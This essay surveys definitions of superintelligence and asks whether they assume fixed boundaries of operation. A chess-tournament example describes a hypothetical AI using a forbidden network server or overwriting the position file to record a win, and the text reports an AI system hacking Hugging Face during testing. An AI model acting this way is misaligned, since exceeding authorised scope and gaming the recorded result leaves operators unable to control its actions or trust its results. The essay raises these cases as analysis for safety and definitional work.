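# How superintelligence is defined, and whether the definitions assume fixed boundaries of operation

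## What superintelligence means and who has to define it

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gives his science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of the term, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. For now, the order uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is far more than philosophers and AI researchers mean by it.

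Whoever drafts the proposal can borrow from sixty years of earlier definitions. These differ on which abilities count, whom the system has to beat, and by how much. Most also don't specify whether the system has to win within fixed boundaries, following the rules and using the means its operators gave it, or can reach the result by any route. A safety engineer would ask about this early on.

### From Good's machine to Bostrom's intellect

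In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a machine able to think might do so "more intelligently than we do". He added that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled. Wilks (2019) quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*

Turing offered no definition, but the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a footnote reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, and he finished the text in May 1964.

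Good's definition requires a machine to far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, so a machine that beats the average mathematician but loses to the best one does not qualify. He opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, a process he named an "intelligence explosion". His optimism depended on the first machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The definition does not require docility, so a machine that obeyed nobody could still meet it.

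The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence". In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields, so a machine that only calculates well does not qualify. He deliberately left open whether a superintelligence is conscious and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community. Bostrom acknowledged that they can do things no single person can, but he argued that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

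A near-identical version in *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) went out to a mailing list in August of the same year, with "greatly outperforms" in place of the paper's "much smarter than". The change matters because one can at least try to measure performance, whereas smartness has to be inferred. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also defines the term by performance, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (p. 22, according to notes for an online *Superintelligence Reading Group*). Later writers mostly start from this definition, and it is what "superintelligence" means when nobody names another.

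### Domains and levels of performance

A cognitive domain is a class of problems that people solve by thinking, such as chess, theorem proving or persuasion. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. An AGI therefore need not be a superintelligence, and a system that far outperforms people in only one domain is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence.

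An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions with some aim. Its environment is everything outside it that it can observe or act on. A chess program's environment may be just a position and an opponent's replies, or it may include a computer, a network and a hall full of people.

Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its entry *Superintelligent* describes five levels of performance within one domain, with a chess example of each.

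| Level | Meaning | In chess |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans | A program that picks legal moves at random |
| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others | A program that sees every short tactic and cannot plan |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time | Deep Blue in 1997, arguably |
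| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin | Today's best engines |
| Optimal | As good as is possible, so that no further ability would help | Perfect play, which nobody has achieved or could yet recognise |

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, losing one game. It could evaluate roughly 200 million positions per second, according to lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, which also treat it as uncontroversial that the best machines since then are considerably stronger than the best human players. Nobody knows how far those machines are from optimal play, because nobody has solved chess.

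Arbital defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal, across all cognitive domains. A careful child can play tic-tac-toe optimally, and no intellect can do better than draw against her, so without the "optimal" condition this one game would disqualify every possible machine. Good's definition has that defect if read literally, since nothing can far surpass a perfect player. Bostrom's avoids it because the phrases "virtually all" and "of interest" allow exceptions such as tic-tac-toe.

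The scale rates one domain at a time. Calling a system superintelligent means making such ratings in very many domains at once, and a chess engine has earned only one of them.

### Three boundaries in one game of chess

A single game of chess has at least three limits, and they fall in different places. Even so, chess seems the clearest case of an activity with fixed limits, and the Notre Dame notes call it "complex but delimited".

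Suppose a tournament organiser invites an AI system to play a grandmaster. The system is a language model inside a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. It runs on one computer in the hall. The disk holds an opening book (a file of well-studied first moves) and a file with the current position. The computer has a network connection, which the organiser has forbidden the system to use during play.

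The rules of a game set its task boundary, which determines which actions and outcomes belong to the game. In chess, bishops move diagonally and checkmate ends the game. Bribing the arbiter is outside the boundary, so it doesn't count even as an illegal move.

The system boundary separates what counts as the player from its environment. One could draw it around the model alone, the model and its harness, or the whole computer with its opening book, or also include the engineer who restarts the machine when it hangs. The rating depends on this choice. A model that plays badly by itself may play superbly when its harness lets it call a chess engine. If that combination beats a grandmaster, someone has to decide whether to credit the model or the larger system.

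Authorised scope is what the operators permit a system to do, even if it is able to do more. In the tournament, the organiser sets this scope by forbidding the system to use the network or write to the position file. The organiser could quickly change both restrictions without changing the rules of chess. Tournament rulebooks tend to include both how the pieces move and what players may bring into the hall, which probably explains some of the confusion between the task boundary and authorised scope.

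| What happens | Under the rules of chess | Who or what did it | Under the organiser's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system finds a reply in the opening book and plays it | Legal move | The player alone, if the line takes in the disk; otherwise the player with help | Permitted |
| The system sends the position to a rented server and plays the answer | Legal move | The player with help, unless someone redraws the line to take in the server | Forbidden |
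| The system overwrites the position file and is suddenly a queen ahead | No chess move at all | The player, acting on its environment | Forbidden |

When the system uses the rented server, all its moves are legal chess, but it has still exceeded its permission. Conversely, if the organiser were running a security test and told the system to tamper with the files, overwriting the position would be authorised even though it is not a move in the game. None of these limits physically prevents the system from acting. The organiser's ban on the network is an instruction, whereas pulling out the cable removes the system's ability to use the network, which is usually more reliable.

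"Fixed boundaries of operation" can therefore mean that the system keeps to the rules of its task, that nothing is added to the system (such as new hardware, extra copies or borrowed tools), or that the system does only what its operators permit. A vendor who promises that a product "operates within fixed boundaries" may be guaranteeing only one of these.

Physical limits are different because they are too remote to affect what happens in a tournament hall. Arbital notes that a superintelligence would still be bounded. It would presumably be neither infinitely fast nor all-knowing, and it would be unable to bring about every outcome that one can describe. But something bounded can still be extreme, as a supernova's heat is, so the existence of these limits doesn't make a superintelligence weak or safe.

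Neither Good nor Bostrom mentions any of the three boundaries. Their definitions do rely on the task boundary in one respect, since rating a system at chess requires specifying what chess is. But that boundary limits what the examiner scores, not necessarily what the system does.

The omission has consequences for anyone who wants to predict behaviour. According to Arbital, to call an agent superintelligent should imply at least that it is instrumentally efficient relative to humans, meaning roughly that no human can spot a better way for it to get what it wants. Write U for the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it, and π for a policy, or plan of action. Suppose someone forecasts that the agent will follow policy π₀, and a human can think of another policy π₁ such that, as far as anyone can see,

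E[U | π₀] < E[U | π₁],

where E[U | π] is the utility that the agent can expect from following π. By default the forecast is then wrong. The agent may not choose π₁ either, since there may be something better still that no human has thought of, but it very probably will not choose π₀.

In the tournament example, the prediction depends on which policies are available to the agent. If it can only choose sequences of legal moves, we should expect excellent chess. If it can also overwrite the position file, and it values only the recorded win, that prediction may fail because tampering is a surer way to win. An agent that also valued a fair game would behave differently, and the term "superintelligent" does not specify what an agent values. Two analysts can therefore use the same definition and make opposite predictions because they assume different limits on the agent's actions, which the definition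 leaves unstated.

### Who needs a definition

Legislators need a definition of superintelligence because they attach penalties to it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. People who recklessly breach certain provisions of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill has not become law. If it did, a developer would want to know before training a system whether that system would meet the definition.

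Treaty drafters have the same need, but their job is harder because inspectors from one country would have to apply the text to a system that another country would rather not show them. They could start with a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants superintelligence development halted. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the petition as covering AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The physicist Max Tegmark told CBS News that a massive cluster of AIs that together were smarter than all 8 billion people "would certainly count". That reading is sensible, but an inspector who examined the cluster one model at a time could find that no single model met the definition.

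Evaluators, the people who test AI systems, have to turn the definition into something they can measure, but they currently have no shared threshold. In the same CBS News article, Tegmark says that people are "so close to being outsmarted", while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans". Part of their disagreement is about the technology, and part is probably because they have different thresholds in mind. Evaluators also have to decide what to record when a system gets its result in a way the test did not allow for. For example, an OpenAI system hacked the AI company Hugging Face while being tested in 2026, which evaluators could record as skill, disobedience, or both.

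Safety analysts have the most to lose from a vague text. They identify hazards, the conditions that can lead to harm, and argue that each one is under control. Much of their work is ruling out possible hazards, and a boundary is a convenient reason to do so. An analyst who assumes that the rules of chess limit what can happen in the tournament has no reason to list tampering with the position file, so the analysis cannot control that hazard.

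### The choices, in order

Someone who sits down to write a definition, or to apply one, has to settle the following. The earlier answers constrain the later ones.

1. Which cognitive domains count, whom the system has to beat in them (a typical person, the best person, or all of humanity working together), and by what margin.
2. Whether a result counts only if the system keeps to the rules of the task, or also if it gets there by other means.
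3. Where the system ends and its environment begins, given that models come with harnesses, tools, copies of themselves and human operators.
4. In a legal text, whether to define the thing by its cognitive ability or by its power over the world.
5. How to test a system against the definition when the system may break the rules of the test.
6. What a safety analysis may assume about a system that meets the definition, first where the boundaries hold and then where the system can change its environment.

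## Choosing the domains, the comparison and the margin

### Which domains count

Some writers call a program such as a chess engine, which far outperforms people in a single domain, a "narrow superintelligence" and keep "general superintelligence" for a system that is ahead in nearly everything. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, rejected this usage as wordier and as a corruption of what Good and Bostrom meant by "superintelligence". He proposed "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one domain or a few. By this definition, a pocket calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold are both savants.

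The choice of word matters most in law. If "superintelligence" included narrow systems, a ban on it would cover pocket calculators. But narrow systems, or savants, can still be dangerous. Sotos argued that malicious people who use savant software to design microbes are the nearer threat, and that such software has to arrive before any superintelligence, which would need the same ability among others. A drafter who accepts this needs a separate rule that names savants.

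Two years later, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind dealt with narrow systems by rating depth and breadth separately. Their paper, *Position* (2023), calls depth "performance" and breadth "generality", and arranges AI systems in a grid named the Levels of AGI. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Level 2 requires performance at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 at the 90th and Level 4 at the 99th. Level 5, "Superhuman", requires outperforming all humans.

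Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid, with the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the game-playing program AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish as examples of narrow Level 5 systems. General Level 5 is called "Artificial Superintelligence", and the grid gives no examples of it. To qualify, a system has to outperform everyone across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. A system with fixed skills would probably not qualify, even if it was the best in the world at each of them.

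According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the original grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they proposed five degrees of it. A system that beats everyone in eight domains out of ten has no obvious place in a grid with only "narrow" and "general" columns. The 2024 copy of the grid has a middle column for "broad" systems, where such a system could go.

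*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Bostrom's definition. It defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a general AI with superhuman abilities across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", and explicitly excludes AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo.

The restriction to human interests is easy to overlook, but it keeps the list of tasks to check manageable. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that human beings are not general intelligences, and quotes a proposal to use "universality" for ability at any task that could practically be tackled in our universe, relevant to people or not. No examiner could list all those tasks, and if a definition required them, a system that had cured every disease could fail to qualify because it was poor at something no person has ever attempted. Human interests change, however. Genewein and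 colleagues mention "current and future human interest" as a possible limit, which helps only if someone can predict what people will want.

Anyone defining superintelligence must also decide how many of the listed domains a system has to master. "All" is the clearest wording but the easiest to evade, since a developer could keep a system outside the definition by leaving out one ability, such as judging a melody. "Most" prevents this, but it would admit a system that is very poor at two-fifths of what people do. "Virtually all" lies between them and gives no number. Sotos drew a diagram of a superintelligence that beats people in 17 of 20 domains, or 85%, and a stricter reader might require 19.

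*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) defines ASI as surpassing human beings in virtually all domains and adds that it "can potentially set its own goals". A drafter should be wary of this addition because it brings autonomy into a definition of ability. A developer could argue that a system which only follows instructions falls outside the definition, however capable the system is.

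### A score that stops at human level

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) took the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapted the tests that psychologists give to people, and each domain is worth up to 10 points in a score out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored as follows.

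| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could learn something in one session and keep it for the next. In one sample question, the system is told that it met a person yesterday and is asked for her name. O'Neill and colleagues still quoted the same two totals in 2026, but they apply only to the models tested, which date from 2023 and 2025, and not to later ones.

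The score cannot identify a superintelligence because its maximum, 100, represents a highly proficient educated adult. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, where the tests run from arithmetic to calculus. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI run that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, but the model behind it could also get at most 10 points for mathematics.

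A score below 100 is useful even for judging a claim of superintelligence. A vendor who claims superiority in virtually all domains has to explain any domain in which the system does worse than an educated adult, and these tests would find such a domain if it is one of the ten. But the tests don't cover every human ability. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a psychologist's list of 16 broad human abilities, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately left out specialised professional knowledge, so a system could score 100 and know less law than any practising lawyer.

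### Whom the system has to beat

Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", but doesn't specify which humans. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, list the possible readings of such phrases: the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, a group, or the whole of humanity. They also retell the apocryphal story of a Yosemite park ranger who found it hard to design a bear-proof bin because the smartest bears overlap in intelligence with the dumbest tourists, whereas a bin that only had to keep out the typical bear would be much easier to build.

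Definitions of superintelligence usually compare a system with the best person, which could mean one person across all tasks or the best person at each task. Suppose the world's best mathematician is a mediocre negotiator. A system could beat her at both by being slightly better at mathematics and a decent amateur at negotiation. It would be much harder to beat her at mathematics and the world's best negotiator at negotiation. The Level 5 wording, "outperforms 100% of humans", implies the harder comparison if the examiner applies it task by task.

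Nobody is an expert in everything, so a system can satisfy one of these readings without outperforming a specialist. Genewein and colleagues concede that a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it in any, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. They place it between AGI and their own definition of ASI.

Their own threshold is much higher. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They give the example of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, roughly equivalent to a whole research field or a large corporation. The ASI must reliably do better than such groups and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

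These hypothetical experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010. The fixed date addresses a problem with any comparison to people, which is that their tools improve. A mathematician with a computer outperforms one without, and a mathematician with an ASI would match the ASI. In the extreme case, humans could pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the question. Genewein and colleagues judge that their experts could not do this within ten years of starting in 2010. A definition that requires performance "better than any human" without stating what equipment the human may use has a threshold that rises every year.

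They also considered defining an ASI as a system that performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans helping it. This "human obsolescence" definition does not need a date, but it may be considerably harder to meet, because people who can add nothing to today's best system might still add something to a better one. The researchers decided against it because the name could wrongly suggest that people would have no role left. Even if people could contribute no further thinking, they would still have to decide which results are worth having.

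Some definitions compare superintelligence with humanity as a whole. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had described ASI as a system more intelligent than all humans put together. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can. As a "bare baseline" it suggests many AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed, and have enormous memory and excellent coordination.

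That baseline combines three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinker or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees, which could not produce a proof in number theory even with more time or in greater numbers.

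Whether a definition covers speed, collective or quality superintelligence depends on whom it compares the system with. A speed superintelligence easily beats one expert who has a deadline, but may lose to a large team that has ten years. A collective superintelligence can beat any individual by numbers alone, as a large company can, although Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and they set the bar at expert collectives to avoid deciding where an individual ends and a collective begins. Only quality superintelligence would be sure to beat a human group of any size, at least on problems that no number of ordinary minds can solve.

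The higher comparisons are hard to test because nobody can hire tens of thousands of experts for ten years in every domain. Old unsolved problems offer a rough substitute. If a whole field tried to prove a theorem for decades without success and a system proves it within a month, the system has probably outperformed the collective on that theorem. Few domains have such problems, and it is hard to name one for persuasion, for example.

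### How far ahead it has to be

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly" exceeds human performance. The Level 5 threshold sets no minimum lead, so a system that narrowly beats the world champion passes it. A definition that requires more than a narrow win has to specify how much more, and in what units.

Many scores have a maximum, so a definition that requires a multiple of the best human's score may be impossible to satisfy. If the best doctor diagnoses a disease correctly 90% of the time, a system with twice her score would have to be right 180% of the time. The definition could instead require half as many errors, which a system would achieve by being right 95% of the time.

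The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ties the margin to the differences among people. Its definition requires the system's lead over the best professionals to be a multiple of the gap between the best and the typical ones. Write t for the typical professional's score, b for the best one's, s for the system's and k for the multiple. The system has to satisfy

s − b ≥ k(b − t).

This formula has the advantage of adapting to each domain. Where top professionals are far above the rest, better performance is evidently possible, and the system must beat the best of them by a wide margin. Where professionals hardly differ, a small lead is enough, which could be too lenient if they are all equally bad. Whether a system can meet the requirement also depends on the test. Suppose typical professionals score 60 in an examination, the best score 80, and k is 2. The system then needs 120, which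 is impossible if the examination is out of 100.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers a full formula. He sorts tasks into families, which are much the same as domains, and has the system and a team of human experts attempt the same tasks under the same constraints. Each attempt gets a quality score between 0 and 1. For a family F, the standardised margin is

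m(F) = (q_A − q_H) / σ, with σ = d / √n.

Here q_A is the system's average quality in the family, q_H is the experts' average, n is the number of tasks, and d is the standard deviation of the differences between the two, task by task. The system counts as superhuman in a family if m(F) reaches a published threshold ζ, for which Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage, written Γ, is the share of families in which it does so:

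Γ = (number of families with m(F) ≥ ζ) / (number of families).

A superintelligence needs Γ of at least 0.95. The formula is easy to compute, and unlike most definitions it requires the examiner to report uncertainty. But it mainly measures how sure the examiner can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose a system leads the experts by 0.01 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, σ is 0.02 and the margin is 0.5, so the system fails. With 400 tasks, σ is 0.005 and the margin is 2, so the same system passes with the same tiny lead. A drafter who wants "greatly" to mean something should require a minimum lead as well as a statistically significant one.

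Two other features of the scheme would surprise a regulator. Chojecki permits the comparison group to be the best automated systems instead of human experts, so two equally capable AIs could each prevent the other from qualifying. He also sets five other conditions, including one on how often the system adds new tools or revises itself, so a system that beat every human team at everything would no longer qualify if it stopped changing.

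### Where nobody can do better

A large lead is impossible in some domains, such as tic-tac-toe and guessing the toss of a fair coin. No intellect can expect to guess more than half the tosses correctly. A definition that requires a lead in every domain therefore needs a clause for those where performance has a ceiling.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), limit their requirement to problems where substantial improvement on human performance is possible. Arbital's definition also covers problems where it isn't, such as tic-tac-toe, and accepts optimal play as sufficient there. The two definitions give nearly the same results, but a system that somehow lost at tic-tac-toe would be disqualified only under Arbital's.

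*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses a more lenient rule, stated in the language of game theory. An AGI is superhuman if it outperforms a human player in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any game, and human experts don't judge its strategy in any game to be below average. The rule allows for tic-tac-toe because ties don't count against the system. But this applies to every other game too, so a system slightly better than people at chess and exactly as good at everything else would count as superhuman.

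A coverage threshold of 95% allows exceptions, as "virtually all" does, because a system can fail in one family in 20. Chojecki states his condition twice, once as 95% coverage and once as a sufficient margin in every family. He notes that the second implies 100% coverage and says he keeps the first "as a reminder". Under the stricter version, a single family of tic-tac-toe games would disqualify any candidate. If the system and the experts all played perfectly, the lead and the standard deviation would both be zero, so the margin would be undefined.

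A perfect score on a test does not always mean that no further improvement is possible in the domain. An examination marked out of 100 has a maximum score, as does the ten-domain AGI score, but people and machines can keep improving at mathematics long after they get full marks. An exemption for domains "in which no improvement is possible" should not apply in such cases, and the examiner needs a harder test. Nobody knows the limit of performance in unsolved games such as chess, so the exemption should require proof from anyone who claims to have reached it.

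A workable version might require the system to be far better than the best human in virtually every domain where far better performance is possible, and at least as good in the rest. The table shows how the definitions so far handle these choices.

| Definition | Domains | Has to beat | Margin | At a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Virtually all of interest | Humans, without saying which | "Greatly" | Relies on "virtually all" |
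| Level 5, general, in Morris and colleagues | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Every person | Any lead | No clause in the level's wording |
| Genewein and colleagues | Virtually all of human interest and activity | Tens of thousands of experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Relies on "virtually all" |
| Chojecki | At least 95% of task families | Expert teams or the best automated systems | About two standard errors | Relies on the spare 5%, unless the stricter version applies |
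| *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* | Every game in a given set | A representative rational player | A lead in one game | Ties are enough |

### A system that is better at most things and worse at one

AI systems perform unevenly across tasks, a pattern researchers often call "jagged". Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because today's models already are. The first candidate for superintelligence will probably be uneven too, so a definition needs a rule for combining its results across domains.

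Take ten domains and give the best human a score of 1 in each. A system scores 2 in eight of them, 1 in the ninth and 0.4 in the tenth. Suppose also that "greatly exceeds" means a score of at least 1.5. The arithmetic mean is

(8 × 2 + 1 + 0.4) / 10 = 1.74,

which is comfortably above 1.5. Other rules give other answers.

| Rule | Result | Superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of at least 1.5 | 1.74 | Yes |
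| Geometric mean of at least 1.5 | 1.59 | Yes |
| Harmonic mean of at least 1.5 | 1.33 | No |
| At least 1.5 in every domain | Lowest score 0.4 | No |
| At least 1.5 in most domains | 80% coverage | Yes |
| At least 1.5 in 95% of domains | 80% coverage | No |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The harmonic mean is ten divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all of these averages as members of one family,

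M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to s_n are the scores and p determines how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. Fourati argues that lower values of p are more faithful to general intelligence because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole.

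Fourati then recalculated the AGI scores of the two OpenAI models. GPT-5 falls from 58% (his figure; the published total is 57%) to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and zero at p = −0.5. Averaging over all values of p from −1 to 1 gives a single score of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. These figures deserve some caution because GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, and the geometric mean (p = 0) of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati gets 16% only because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and a smaller one would have produced a lower result.

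Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but 0% on storing memories would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score.

Strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system that is bad at mental arithmetic but excellent at programming can write itself a calculator, so its low mark for arithmetic hardly matters. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and distrust them. Current models compensate for missing long-term memory by rereading enormous amounts of text, which takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Whether the 0.4 in the example is crippling therefore depends on which domain it is and whether the other nine can compensate for it, which an average doesn't show.

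Coverage has a different weakness, because the result depends on how someone divides abilities into domains. In the example, the system passes in eight domains out of ten. If the examiner splits each of those eight into five narrower ones (algebra, geometry and so on in place of mathematics) and leaves the other two alone, the system passes in 40 out of 42, or just over 95%, and the same system now counts as a superintelligence. A legal or technical definition that uses coverage has to fix its list of domains in advance, and someone other than the developer should probably write that list.

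The ninth domain, where the system only equals the best human, might have a performance ceiling. Counting it as a pass raises coverage to 90%, and removing it from the list gives eight out of nine, or 89%. Either way, the system fails the 95% rule, which allows no failures in a list of only ten domains. Changing the comparison from the best human to an expert team has a larger effect. If the team would score 2.5 in each of the eight strong domains, the system's score of 2 is 0.8 of the team's, and the system no longer leads in any domain.

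A system's weak domain may not matter for safety, since a system that is poor at music could still be dangerous in computer attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from both AGI and superintelligence, and note that some such systems could arrive before AGI. Rules about those abilities do not need to wait for agreement on how to average a system's abilities across domains.

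### Whether anyone can settle the term

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that AGI, at least, is a contested term rather than merely an imprecise one, like some terms in politics and art whose competent users go on disagreeing after they have all the facts. A definition such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three parameters unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. People choose these parameters to suit different scientific, commercial and regulatory purposes, so a committee could not settle the definition by filling in the missing numbers, and more evidence about the systems would not make people agree.

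As a demonstration, Aguilera Briones used several families of definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the Levels of AGI, the ten-domain score, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It couldn't be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, as the paper acknowledges, so another scorer might get different results. But the definitions do disagree. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, and more testing won't show which matters more.

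Agreement on a definition is less likely when money depends on it. Fletcher and Khan describe leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. A declaration of AGI would then have cut Microsoft off from the results, so neither company could be neutral about where the threshold lay. Aguilera Briones therefore proposes to audit definitions as well as score them, by asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. Legislators could ask the same questions of anyone who offers them a definition of superintelligence.

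Genewein and colleagues partly answer this by treating intelligence as a continuum, based on a theoretical measure that averages performance over all computable tasks. They argue that nobody needs to say exactly where AGI or ASI begins, as long as the two are clearly far apart. People use "red" and "orange" successfully without agreeing on the wavelength where one becomes the other. A system that outperformed whole research fields at virtually everything would be a superintelligence under almost any of the rules above, whatever p or ζ someone chose.

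The reply works well against the complaint that the term is vague, but less well against the complaint that it is contested, because placing systems on a continuum requires agreement on what to measure. That agreement is missing in the example with ten domains, where the system is well above the best human by the mean and well below by the minimum, and no point on a single scale represents both.

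Researchers can usually study systems with uneven abilities without deciding whether they count as superintelligent, but a court would have to decide that to rule on whether a developer had built a forbidden system. The statute would have to specify the domains, the people or teams used for comparison, the margin by which a system must outperform them, and how to combine the results.

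## Deciding whether the rules of a task bind the system

Suppose a statute defining superintelligence specifies the domains, the human comparison group and the margin by which a system must outperform that group, and one of the domains is chess. A system wins every game against grandmasters, sometimes by playing superb moves and sometimes by tampering with the computer that records the moves. Whether it has outperformed people at chess depends on whether "chess" means winning within the rules or getting a win recorded by any means.

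### The game on paper and the game in a room

In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky calls a game "logical" when we treat it, for a thought experiment, as having only its mathematical structure. In logical chess, the universe contains only a board and two players, and the rules are the laws of physics. Cheating is impossible because no available action would count as cheating. In a real game, a player can also bribe, drug, or shoot the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while he isn't looking.

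A real game of chess differs from logical chess even when the players obey every rule, because it gives an able player more to work with. For example, she may choose a legal move because it is likely to fool an opponent who is tired and hates defending. That reason has nothing to do with the mathematics of the board.

An analyst who omits tampering with the position file from a list of hazards has treated a real tournament as logical chess, usually without noticing.

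### Rich domains and uncontainable agents

Yudkowsky classes real chess as a rich domain and logical chess as a domain that is not rich. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

- It is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best strategies.
- What we know of its workings doesn't let us easily prove that some event cannot happen or that some goal is out of reach.

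Logical tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and a laptop can quickly check them all to prove that a careful player never loses. Logical chess is too large to search, but we can still prove some things about it, such as that a player with only a king left can never deliver checkmate, however clever she is. When people play either game in a real room, there is also an opponent's nerves, a table and perhaps some electronics, so the proofs no longer cover everything that can happen. Real tic-tac-toe is therefore richer than logical Go, although Go is a far harder game.

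An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their heads, or say precisely what it can and cannot do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but she can easily contain it in the wider world because she knows it won't reach out and upset the board. Her confidence depends on what the program can access, and she would have less reason for it if her opponent were a language model whose harness could run commands on the tournament computer.

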